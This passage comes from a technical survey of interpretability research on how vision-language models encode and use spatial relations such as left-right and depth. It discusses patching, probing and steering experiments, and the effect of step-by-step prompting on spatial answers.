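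| Question, with Qwen3-VL-4B | Images | Answer followed the question words | Answer followed the visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is this? | Shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Which object is this? | Photographs | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | Shapes | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | Photographs | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Where is one object in the image? | Shapes | 0% | 100% |
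| Where is one object in the image? | Photographs | 89.9% | 10.1% |

For relations, the answer nearly always followed the question words, even though the visual tokens still held the original layout. On photographs, this happened 98.7% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B and 99.1% in Qwen3-VL-32B, while the rate for shapes in the 8B model was lower, at 79.5%. These results are good evidence that the model normally gets the relation through the question rather than reading it from the image at the last token. Patching one layer at a time gave a similar pattern for relations in InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, with somewhat weaker effects.

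When information passes through the question words, this does not necessarily mean that the model is comparing two objects. In the scenes with shapes, the reference was always in the centre, so the target's location in the image was enough to answer. For questions about the location of a single object, information also passed through the question words when the image was a photograph, but not when it showed one shape on a white background. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a crowded scene, the model first has to find the object named in the question. This would explain why locations become attached to object words even when no comparison is needed.

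The experiment also replaced every word in the question, not just the object names. It is therefore stronger evidence for the general claim that the relation passes through the question than for the specific claim about object names. The specific claim relies on mirror swapping and steering.

Qwen3-VL-4B can use other routes when researchers block the usual one. When Salazar and colleagues prevented the question words from attending to the image, accuracy on relations fell by 34.9 points for photographs but only 10.5 for shapes. Preventing the last token from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for photographs and did not lower it for shapes. The model could also still recognize objects when they blocked the direct route from the visual tokens to the last token, which object recognition normally uses.

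## Whether wrong answers come from wrong encoding or from failure to use it

Suppose a mug is to the left of a plate and a vision-language model answers "right". The model may have encoded the wrong location for the mug and based its answer on that. Or it may have encoded both objects' locations correctly but not used them to answer.

These explanations predict different results. If the model encodes the wrong location, the location researchers read from the hidden states should put the mug on the wrong side mostly when the answer is wrong, and inserting the correct location should fix the answer. If the model encodes the correct location but doesn't use it, researchers should be able to read it about as well before wrong answers as before right ones, and only changing how later layers use it should help. There are also intermediate cases, where the location is correct but too weak to outweigh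 other influences, or where the model uses it in reverse.

The explanation can also depend on which tokens researchers examine. Suppose the visual tokens correctly encode a mug on the left, but attention copies the location of a spoon on the right into the hidden state at the word "mug". Researchers who examine the visual tokens would conclude that the model failed to use a correct location, while those who examine the hidden state at "mug" would conclude that the model encoded the wrong one.

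### Wrong locations at the object words

Kang and colleagues looked for wrong locations in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which they chose because these models made the most mistakes on COCO-spatial. They read each object's position from the hidden state at its name, using the horizontal and vertical directions of their spatial IDs. They then compared the gap between the two objects with the true gap:

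deviation = (target − reference, as read from the model) − (target − reference, true positions)

In both models, the deviations for wrong answers shifted towards negative values, which Kang and colleagues interpret as locations that contradict the truth. They conclude that the later, language-based stage was not at fault, because the answers followed the locations it received. But a negative deviation doesn't always mean the order is reversed. If the true gap is 2 and the model's gap is 0.5, the deviation is −1.5, although the target is still on the correct side. Some of these errors could therefore come from a weakly encoded location rather than a reversed one.

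To find where the errors began, the researchers blurred the target in the photograph and, separately, four regions that contained neither object. They measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell:

sensitivity = fall after blurring the target − largest fall after blurring another region

In LLaVA, sensitivity was lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which suggests that the vision encoder had not found the target. Llama showed no such difference, so Kang and colleagues place its errors after the encoder, where the model should transfer locations from the image to the text. They call both conclusions preliminary.

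Sensitivity could also be low because the model finds the mug but uses its location backwards. Blurring the mug could then make the correct answer more likely, which would lower the score. The result for LLaVA could therefore come from a mistake made after the encoder has worked correctly.

The researchers also inserted the correct spatial IDs at the object words, using synthetic images. Insertion at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy by 13.4 points, while Llama's rose by about 1 point at best, partly because it made fewer mistakes to begin with. LLaVA's backbone can evidently use a correct location when it has one. However, because the IDs were inserted at the object words and not the visual tokens, the test can't distinguish a poor encoder from a failure to transfer the information it encoded.

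Their training test on Qwen2-VL-2B gives more direct evidence about the encoder. They trained only the MLPs in the last six layers of the vision encoder, and accuracy on COCO-spatial rose even without the extra penalty for wrong spatial IDs. Both versions were at 84% after 1,600 steps, and accuracy later reached 91% with the penalty and 85% without it. Since the language backbone never changed, it must already have been able to use better information from the encoder. This may not be true of other models, because SpatialLadder's improvement came from its backbone.

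### When attention misses the object

Attention could attach the wrong location to an object's name even if the visual tokens are correct. *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traced where models attend in the image as they answer spatial questions. Only about 10% of LLaVA-1.5's attention went to visual tokens, but increasing attention evenly across those tokens did not help. Answers were more likely to be correct when attention fell on the objects.

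Their method, AdaptVis, therefore changes how the model distributes its attention within the image. It sharpens attention when the model's confidence in its answer is high and spreads it more widely when confidence is low. If two patches have attention scores of 2 and 1, they split the attention between them 73% to 27%. Doubling the scores sharpens the split to 88% and 12%, while halving them spreads it to 62% and 38%. Sharpening helps if attention is already on the right part of the image, and spreading may bring in an object that the model has missed.

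AdaptVis improved scores by up to 50 points on benchmarks such as What'sUp and VSR without training. Because it doesn't change the vision encoder, gains this large suggest that the visual tokens often contain information that the model fails to use. Some of the gain could also come from a change in the model's bias toward particular answers. Chen and colleagues also found that attention patterns differed clearly between familiar relations, such as "on the left side of", and unfamiliar ones, such as "in front of".

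*Attention in Space* (2026) reports that attention heads specialised for spatial functions are scarce in several families of VLMs. Strengthening these heads improved accuracy and removing them reduced it. The heads therefore affect the answers, but this doesn't establish that their scarcity causes the errors.

### Strengthening a weak signal

Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested whether a model can make mistakes because its position signal is correct but too weak. They took the directions that their linear probes use to recognise an object's position and added them to every visual token before the language backbone:

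new visual token = old visual token + strength × probe direction

Each COCO-spatial question was asked twice, once for each order of the two possible relations. An example counted as correct only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score 25%.

For their main results, the researchers tried strengths from 1 to 15 on each failed example and kept the one that worked best. They describe this as an upper bound, because choosing the strength this way requires knowing the correct answer. They also report results with one fixed strength.

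| Model | No change | Random directions, best strength per example | Probe directions, fixed strength | Probe directions, best strength per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 57% | 65% | 72% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 65% | 77% | 82% |
| Pixtral-12B | 90% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

Even the fixed strength was chosen because it worked best on the same failures used to score it. In a stricter test, the researchers chose the strength using about 70% of the failures and tested it on the rest. For Qwen2-VL-2B, this corrected 10 of 31 left-right failures and 8 of 21 above-below failures, while random directions corrected 5 and 4. For Gemma-3-4B, it corrected 9 of 41 left-right failures, only two more than random directions, and 6 of 21 above-below failures, where random directions corrected none.

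The method did better on What'sUp. On the merged photographs, it corrected 58% of Gemma's held-out failures, compared with 13% for random directions. On the depth relations "in front of" and "behind", it corrected 14 of Qwen2-VL-2B's 20 held-out failures, compared with 6 for random directions.

The accuracy figures in the table include the failures that the change corrected but don't subtract any correct answers that it made wrong. Qwen2-VL-2B originally got 264 of 440 examples right, and the best strengths corrected 96 of its 176 failures, so the published 82% is (264 + 96) ÷ 440. When a model had failed in only one option order, the researchers retested only that order. A change that simply made the model favour the other option could therefore count as a correction, even if it made the model's answer wrong in the order it had originally got right.

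It is also unclear why the method works. The published formula adds the same vector to every visual token, so it doesn't directly increase the difference between the left and right sides of the image. In Qwen2-VL-2B, directions trained on left-right examples corrected 33% of above-below failures, and directions trained on above-below examples corrected 35%. Cui, Prakash and colleagues suggest that the two axes share a code for "first" and "second". Alternatively, part of the gain may have little to do with location. The trained directions corrected more failures than random ones, which makes a weak location signal plausible in these small models but doesn't show how many errors it causes. Qwen2-VL-7B failed on only 11 examples, and the method corrected 3 of them.

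*Beyond Semantics* (2025) gives a different reason why the position signal could be too weak. It argues that visual-token vectors are so large that they overwhelm position information in attention. Normalising their size improved performance on spatial tasks without harming the model's semantic understanding.

CLIP-style models may also fail to use what they encode. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports that these models' image-caption scores don't reflect information about spatial direction that their frozen encoders retain. For "in front of" and "behind", however, the paper uses height in the image as a substitute for depth, so those results don't show that the encoders represent depth.

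### Readable depth and misleading height

There is stronger evidence that a model can encode a relation correctly and still answer wrongly when the question is about depth. Zou and Marttinen located the visual tokens for two objects, A and B, and averaged the hidden states for each. They then trained a linear probe to find a direction that shows which object is closer:

depth score = direction · (average state of A − average state of B)

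A positive score means that A is closer. The probe was trained on rendered scenes in which neither height nor size predicted depth, to keep it from relying on either. When the closer object was higher in the image, the depth score gave the right order in 99.0% of scenes, but Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in only 42.8%.

The rendered scenes also contained fog that varied with distance, so the score may partly reflect how hazy each object looks. The probe was already 99.7% accurate on the vectors that enter the language backbone. On photographs, which lack this artificial cue, its accuracy ranged from 83% to 92% across layers. The score also depended on the image. When height was misleading, the score was right 82.6% of the time with the original photograph and 40.3% with a grey one.

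Zou and Marttinen then strengthened the depth information to see whether the answers would follow it. They used the sign of the depth score, without consulting the correct answer:

- each token of the object with the closer score: new state = old state + strength × direction
- each token of the other object: new state = old state − strength × direction

The table shows accuracy before and after the change.

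| Model | Rendered scenes, misleading height | Photographs, misleading height | Photographs, height and size agree with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8% → 71.4% | 75.0% → 80.6% | 89.2% → 87.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0% → 84.4% | 69.4% → 77.8% | 89.2% → 86.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4% → 47.0% | 46.5% → 61.8% | 86.2% → 85.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.2% → 48.6% | 54.9% → 53.5% | 84.6% → 84.6% |
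| InternVL3-38B | 24.2% → 32.2% | 63.2% → 63.2% | 87.5% → 87.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8% → 57.0% | 52.8% → 47.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |

Writing random directions into Qwen3-VL-8B left its accuracy on the rendered scenes at 41.5%, and writing the depth direction at the final token raised it only to 47.6%. Reversing the change moved the answers the other way. These controls show that the effect depends on both the direction and the choice of tokens.

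But the change also strengthens the depth signal. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the vector added to each token in the rendered scenes was as long as an average hidden state. The method also uses only the sign of the depth score, so even a faint difference becomes a large one. The results show that later layers can use depth information when it is strong, but they don't show that those layers had failed to use an equally clear signal before the change.

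The natural signal does influence some answers. Before the change, Qwen3-VL-8B's preference tracked the depth score in photographs, but only weakly in the rendered scenes. The model may therefore use depth information more readily in ordinary images than the 99.0% and 42.8% suggest. The method also didn't help on every benchmark. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on CV-Bench depth questions from 95.7% to 93.5%.

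### Depth answers that go the wrong way

Liao and colleagues describe a different problem, in which the model uses depth information but reverses it. Their front-back questions come from ViewSpatial and ask for directions from the camera's perspective. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse with the original photograph than with a grey image, although a probe could recover the benchmark's answer from the model's hidden states 77% of the time. Replacing the photograph with an unrelated one also raised accuracy, from 32% to 46%, so the improvement was not specific to the grey image. The result is based on 153 questions.

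Steering experiments gave similar results. In seven of the eight models tested, moving the hidden state along the depth direction made the probe's reading more accurate but the model's answers less accurate. In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the hidden state by about 180 degrees in one plane raised accuracy from 21% to 77%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same kind of rotation raised accuracy by only 9 points, while further training a small part of the model raised it by 43.

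Qwen2.5-VL-7B reverses depth only on some questions. It scored 99.5% on What'sUp questions about "in front of" and "behind", and 72.8% on questions from another benchmark, 3DSRBench, about which object is closer to the camera. Both scores fell to about chance when the images were replaced with unrelated photographs. Liao and colleagues conclude that the reversal is specific to front-back questions asked from the camera's perspective.

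A simpler explanation may be that the model and the benchmark use different meanings of "in front". From a camera's perspective, it can mean nearer to the camera or further ahead in the direction the camera faces. A model that judges depth well but uses the opposite meaning from the benchmark would score far below chance. This mismatch would also explain the steering results, because the researchers derived the depth direction from the benchmark's labels. It would explain the rotation's success too, since reversing every answer of a model that scores 21% would give 79%.

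Rewording the ViewSpatial options as "closer" and "farther" raised accuracy only to 33%. If the answer key is right, the ambiguity of "front" can't fully explain the errors. But the same model correctly identified the closer object 73% of the time on 3DSRBench, so ViewSpatial's answer key is worth checking against measured distances. Liao and colleagues also suspect a conflict between conventions, though they attribute it to what the models learned in training.

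### Differences between relations and models

The blank-image study covers fourteen VLMs, so relations can be compared within the same model. The table gives accuracy on ViewSpatial for seven of the models, with the two possible answers weighted equally.

| Model | Left-right | Above-below | Front-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 65.8% | 57.5% | 38.1% |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.0% | 90.0% | 28.2% |
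| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.7% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.6% | 69.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.7% | 94.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.8% | 78.4% | 45.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.8% | 74.5% | 42.2% |

For left and right, the models that scored well relied on the photograph, so they must encode much of the relevant information. Their remaining errors probably have several causes. Wrongly or weakly encoded locations are a likely cause in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the training test suggests that the encoder provides poor information in Qwen2-VL-2B. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, a tendency to give the same answer whatever the image shows seems to matter more. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that 65.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong left-right answers matched its answer to a blank image, compared with 49.9% of its correct ones, and the gap was larger in the 3B model. In InternVL3-2B, wrong answers were no more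 likely than correct ones to match the blank-image answer, so the same explanation doesn't fit.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70% on ViewSpatial's above-below questions even with a grey image. Liao and colleagues attribute the above-below answers to a default towards "above", but always answering "above" would score only 50% when both answers have equal weight. The model must also have used the names of the objects, perhaps expecting a lamp to be above a table. Many errors may therefore come from expectations about objects, regardless of the locations the model has encoded. The same model scored 99.5% on What'sUp questions about "on" and "under", but 47.6% when the photograph was unrelated, so its reliance on these expectations depends on the question.

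Front-back scores tend to be lowest in the models that do best on the other two relations, but a mismatch of conventions would also produce this pattern. The results with misleading height are better evidence that a model can encode depth correctly and fail to use it, particularly in Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, though they don't rule out poor encoding in other models. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, models performed at chance when an image contained only one cue to depth, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether they missed the cue or failed to use it. Gemma-4's results are harder to explain as either poor encoding or a failure to use what was encoded. When Zou and Marttinen strengthened the depth signal in Gemma-4-12B on photographs where height and size agreed with depth, most of the new errors occurred even though the depth score was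 correct about which object was closer.

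## How the wording of the instruction changes what reaches the answer

How the user asks for the answer may also affect whether a model uses a location it has encoded. In August 2026, Wang and Xu tested this by keeping the image and question the same and changing only the instruction at the end of the prompt. When they told models to think step by step, changing the location encoded at the object's name rarely changed which answer the model was about to give. When they asked for a description of where the object was, the effect came back in all ten models. However, this difference may depend more on when a model is ready to answer than on how it uses the location.

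### One question, seven instructions

Wang and Xu asked each model which quarter of a photograph contained an object, for example "In which quadrant is the mug?" The options were (A) top-left, (B) top-right, (C) bottom-left and (D) bottom-right. The photographs came from RefCOCO, a dataset in which people described particular objects in everyday scenes. Wang and Xu used 30 or 50 photographs for each quadrant, depending on the model. The question has no reference object, so it tests an object's location in the image rather than its relation to another object.

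The prompt ended with one of seven instructions:

- answer with only the letter
- give the letter, then explain
- give a brief reason, then the letter
- think about it, then give a labelled final answer
- think step by step
- describe where you see the object, then answer with only the letter
- note the object's position relative to the centre, then answer with only the letter

### Direction patching

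To change the location inside the model, Wang and Xu used a method they call direction patching. It is a form of steering that builds on the spatial IDs of Kang and colleagues. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the object's name over all photographs with the object in the same quadrant. They then pushed the state towards a wrong quadrant:

new state = old state + 5 × (average state for the new quadrant − average state for the true quadrant)

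Suppose the mug is at the top left and each hidden state has only two numbers. If the average is (−1, 1) for top-left objects and (1, 1) for top-right ones, the difference is (2, 0). Adding five times that difference to a state of (3, 4) at "mug" gives (13, 4). The model then continues its computation, and the researchers read the scores for the four letters at the first token of the reply. If the change raises B's score from 5 to 6.8 while A's stays at 6, the model is now more likely to answer B than A.

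The measure subtracts the usual random-direction baseline:

effect = share of tests that favour the new quadrant − same share with a random direction of equal length

With 200 photographs and three wrong quadrants for each, there are 600 tests. If the real direction produces the new letter in 170 of them and random directions do so in 30, the effect is (170 − 30) ÷ 600, or 0.23. The effect was 0.236 for InternVL3-8B when it had to answer with only the letter. Using the wrong axis, or changing a word that did not name the object, gave effects between −0.02 and 0.03.

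### When the location starts to matter

Under the letter-only instruction, the effect on RefCOCO was close to zero up to about layer 8. It peaked at layers 12 to 16 in the models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and at layers 20 to 32 in the larger ones. Wang and Xu conclude that location directions exist in early layers but influence the answer only in later layers.

The evidence for this delay is mixed. The researchers who reported it did not measure how well the early layers encode location and relied on earlier work instead. The mirror-swapping experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that locations mostly reach object names in the middle layers, so there may be little to amplify before then. The delay was shorter on photographs from GQA. In the four models with full results, the effect was already about 0.08 at layer 4, and in Janus-Pro-7B it reached 0.198 at layer 8.

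### Step-by-step reasoning and visual description

The table gives the effect at the best layer for each instruction.

| Model | Letter only | Think step by step | Describe where the object is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.136 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.089 | 0.003 | 0.117 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.168 | 0.006 | 0.103 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.168 | 0.042 | 0.153 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.236 | 0.000 | 0.164 |
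| InternVL3-14B | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.178 | 0.000 | 0.092 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.081 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.403 |

With step-by-step instructions, the effect was at most 0.006 in eight of the ten models. With the visual description, it was positive in all ten, and the other visual instruction gave similar results. Wang and Xu report a 5.8-fold increase over the letter-only instruction for Janus, but they compare the two instructions at the layer where the visual effect peaks. That peak, 0.403, is about a quarter higher than the letter-only effect at its own best layer.

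They also tested two models on two-object questions from COCO-spatial. For left and right, the effect in LLaVA-OneVision-7B was 0.170 with the letter-only instruction and zero with step-by-step reasoning, while the effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed above 0.2 with both. The pattern therefore extends to at least one real relation. For above and below, the effects were much smaller, and LLaVA had none with either instruction.

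### Is the model about to give a letter?

Wang and Xu attribute the difference to the kind of reasoning. They argue that abstract reasoning in text stops information at the object's name from reaching the answer, while visual description lets it through. A simpler possible explanation is that the instructions change what kind of token comes next. After "Answer with only the letter", the next token should be a letter. After "Let's think step by step", it is more likely to be the start of a sentence, so the scores for A, B, C and D at that point may have little to do with the answer. Both visual instructions end by asking for only the letter, so a letter should come next there too.

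The researchers argue that the amount of intermediate text can't explain their result, because the visual instruction also calls for a description before the answer. But they read the scores before the model has written anything, and a model might skip the description and give the letter immediately. Accuracy in full replies was within 8 points of letter-only accuracy in every model, which is consistent with models skipping the description. A useful test would be a step-by-step instruction that also ends with "then answer with only the letter".

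The results for colour also make it less likely that the explanation is specific to location. When the question was about an object's colour, step-by-step instructions removed the effect in all ten models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Wang and Xu checked the timing in three models. They let each model reason normally, found the point just before it gave its answer letter, and changed the object's name in the question at layer 16. The effect on the favoured letter was 0.125 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, about three quarters of its letter-only value, but 0.011 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and −0.005 in InternVL3-8B. Timing therefore seems to explain much of the missing effect in LLaVA. The other two results are harder to interpret because the models have already written out their reasoning by then, and it may include the original location.

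### What a near-zero effect leaves open

The location can influence the scores without changing which letter scores highest. In InternVL3-8B, direction patching raised the new letter's score by an average of 1.85 with the letter-only instruction and 0.42 with step-by-step reasoning. Across the four models with published figures, the step-by-step gain was 17 to 40% of the letter-only gain. Doubling the strength of the patch still had little or no effect on which letter scored highest in the eight models.

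The effect can also reappear at the last token of the prompt. With step-by-step reasoning on GQA photographs, Wang and Xu found almost no effect from adding the same directions at the object's name. Adding them at the last token gave an effect of 0.182 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 0.148 in InternVL3-8B at the best layer. This is compatible with the patching studies in which locations pass from object names to the last token. In Janus, the effect did not reappear with this instruction. The last-token results on RefCOCO are less reliable because the published figures conflict. For InternVL3-8B at layer 20, with the same strength and the letter-only instruction, one table gives 0.461 and another 0.004.

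Full replies are a more practical test. The researchers changed the object's name before the model began to write, let it generate up to 128 tokens, and scored the final answer. The table shows accuracy for six of the ten models before and after steering towards a wrong quadrant.

| Model | Letter only | Think step by step | Describe where the object is |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.8% → 36.9% | 55.8% → 40.6% | 57.5% → 36.9% |
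| InternVL3-14B | 81.7% → 65.6% | 60.8% → 47.8% | 82.5% → 64.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.8% → 32.8% | 45.8% → 30.3% | 50.8% → 38.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55.8% → 46.4% | 55.8% → 49.4% | 60.0% → 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.2% → 53.6% | 20.0% → 18.6% | 72.5% → 57.8% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 50.0% → 50.0% | 41.7% → 41.1% | 57.5% → 60.3% |

With step-by-step reasoning, steering lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, InternVL3-14B and Gemma-3-12B by 13 to 16 percentage points, even though its immediate effect in these models was zero or close to it. The location encoded at the object's name can therefore still affect an answer that comes many tokens later. Some of the drop may come from general disruption, because the accuracy figures aren't adjusted for the effect of steering in random directions. On a separate measure that is adjusted for this, the three models chose the new quadrant 6 to 12 percentage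 points more often after steering than after a random change.

The low step-by-step scores also need careful interpretation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 20.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and InternVL2.5-8B scored only 4.2%. The 128-token limit probably explains much of this. In a related test with the same limit, more than a third of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies contained no readable answer.

### Janus and the single attention head

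Janus-Pro-7B had the largest internal effect of any model, but steering hardly changed its accuracy with any instruction. Wang and Xu suggest that Janus generates its replies through a route that these directions don't capture. The choice of layer could also explain the result, because they steered Janus at layer 16 in the accuracy test, while its letter-only effect peaked at layer 12. On GQA photographs, that effect fell from 0.315 at layer 12 to 0.002 at layer 16.

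To find what blocks the effect in InternVL3-8B, the researchers removed one attention head at a time under the step-by-step instruction. Removing head 21 in layer 27 raised the effect by 0.063, compared with only 0.007 under the letter-only instruction. They describe this head as a candidate for the component that blocks the effect.

The baseline makes this result hard to accept. Before the head was removed, the effect was 0.095 in this experiment but exactly 0.000 in the paper's other results for the same model, layer, strength and instruction. If 0.095 is right, some of the effect was already reaching the answer, and removing the head increased it to about 0.158. If 0.000 is right, something else about the experiment had changed. The letter-only baseline, 0.236, does match the other results. A similar search in LLaVA-OneVision-7B found no comparable head, and the effect for its best candidate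 fell from 0.040 to 0.013 with more photographs.

### Does step-by-step reasoning lower accuracy?

Wang and Xu offer their result as a possible mechanism for an earlier finding that step-by-step prompting lowers accuracy on spatial tasks. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found an average drop of about 3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 59.7%. Its accuracy fell less on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench (77.2% to 75.9%) than on the three-dimensional part (83.8% to 76.1%).

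Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept most of its internal effect with step-by-step reasoning but still lost accuracy, so a blocked route from the object's name can't be the whole explanation for the loss.

Invented visual details are another possible cause. Kancheti and colleagues replaced the images with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76.4% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% of the time when it reasoned first. One reasoning model, ViGoRL, described a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image with trees higher up, gave coordinates for the entrance, and answered "below". After writing such a description, a model may base its answer on that text instead of the image.

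Step-by-step reasoning can help one model and hurt another. Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested it on COCO-spatial, again counting an answer as correct only if the model got it right with the options in both orders. With reasoning, Qwen2-VL-2B improved from 60.0% to 75.2%, while Gemma-3-4B fell from 52.7% to 46.4%. Reasoning corrected 65% of Qwen's errors and made 18% of its correct answers wrong. For Gemma, it corrected 36% of errors and made 44% of correct answers wrong.

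Gemma's written reasoning often described the layout correctly but then attached the relation to the wrong object. In one case, when asked about a bird, the model wrote that the giraffe was above the bird and answered "above". The model was confusing the target with the reference object, an error that a question about a single object's quadrant cannot reveal.

The same test is also a fairer way to measure the effect of amplifying position directions in the visual tokens, because it counts correct answers that amplification makes wrong. At one fixed strength, amplification raised accuracy to 70.9% in Qwen2-VL-2B but only to 53.6% in Gemma-3-4B. Asking Qwen to reason produced a larger net gain, though it made nearly three times as many correct answers wrong.

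### Solutions that remain in the hidden states

A model whose written reasoning leads to a wrong answer may still have the information needed for the right one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using arithmetic word problems and two text-only models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied the hidden state of one token in the written reasoning into the last token of a run in which the model had to answer directly. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers. At least one copy led to the correct answer for more than 99% of the problems, including nearly all of those where the original reasoning had failed.

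That figure is generous because each problem gets a very large number of attempts. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful copies with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the correct answer. Many successful copies made the model write out reasoning steps. In those cases, the copied state may have prompted the model to solve the problem again rather than supplying the solution. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), found that a linear probe could predict which states would lead to a correct answer.

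These arithmetic results are only an analogy for spatial questions. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 8.7% to 84.6% because the problems require several calculations in sequence. A question about left and right mainly requires the model to find two objects and compare their positions, so writing out steps helps less.

### Newer reasoning models

Wang and Xu tested models from 2024 and 2025, none of them a dedicated reasoning model, so their internal results may not apply to models trained to reason at length. The evidence on newer reasoning models comes from their answers and written reasoning, and it is mixed. Kancheti and colleagues found that reasoning made almost no difference on average. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 65.4% with reasoning and 66.1% without, and GPT-5 scored 69.0% and 69.7%. But in *Why Far Looks Up*, reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.2's answers about depth,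 so the effect depends on the task.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared replies with and without reasoning in twelve open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, using images of objects built from coloured blocks. Reasoning raised accuracy by 13.9 points on counting the colours but lowered it on counting the blocks. More reasoning did not fix this, and the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B on counting blocks fell from 37.4% without reasoning to 19.8% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The researchers also annotated 44 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and found a misreading of the image in 42.

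Correct answers can also follow from faulty reasoning. Sousa and colleagues used a second model to check written reasoning against a labelled description of each scene, mostly for questions involving left and right. Four of the nine reasoning models they tested had at least 79% accuracy, yet more than 39% of their correct answers came with reasoning that did not fit the scene. The study did not compare the models' performance with reasoning on and off.

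Training can tie the reasoning more closely to the image. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) trained versions of Gemma-3-4B to mark image regions as they reasoned. These versions clearly outperformed both the original model and a version trained to reason in text alone. The text-only version's replies kept getting shorter during training, so their lead over it may partly reflect a failure in its training rather than the benefit of marking regions.
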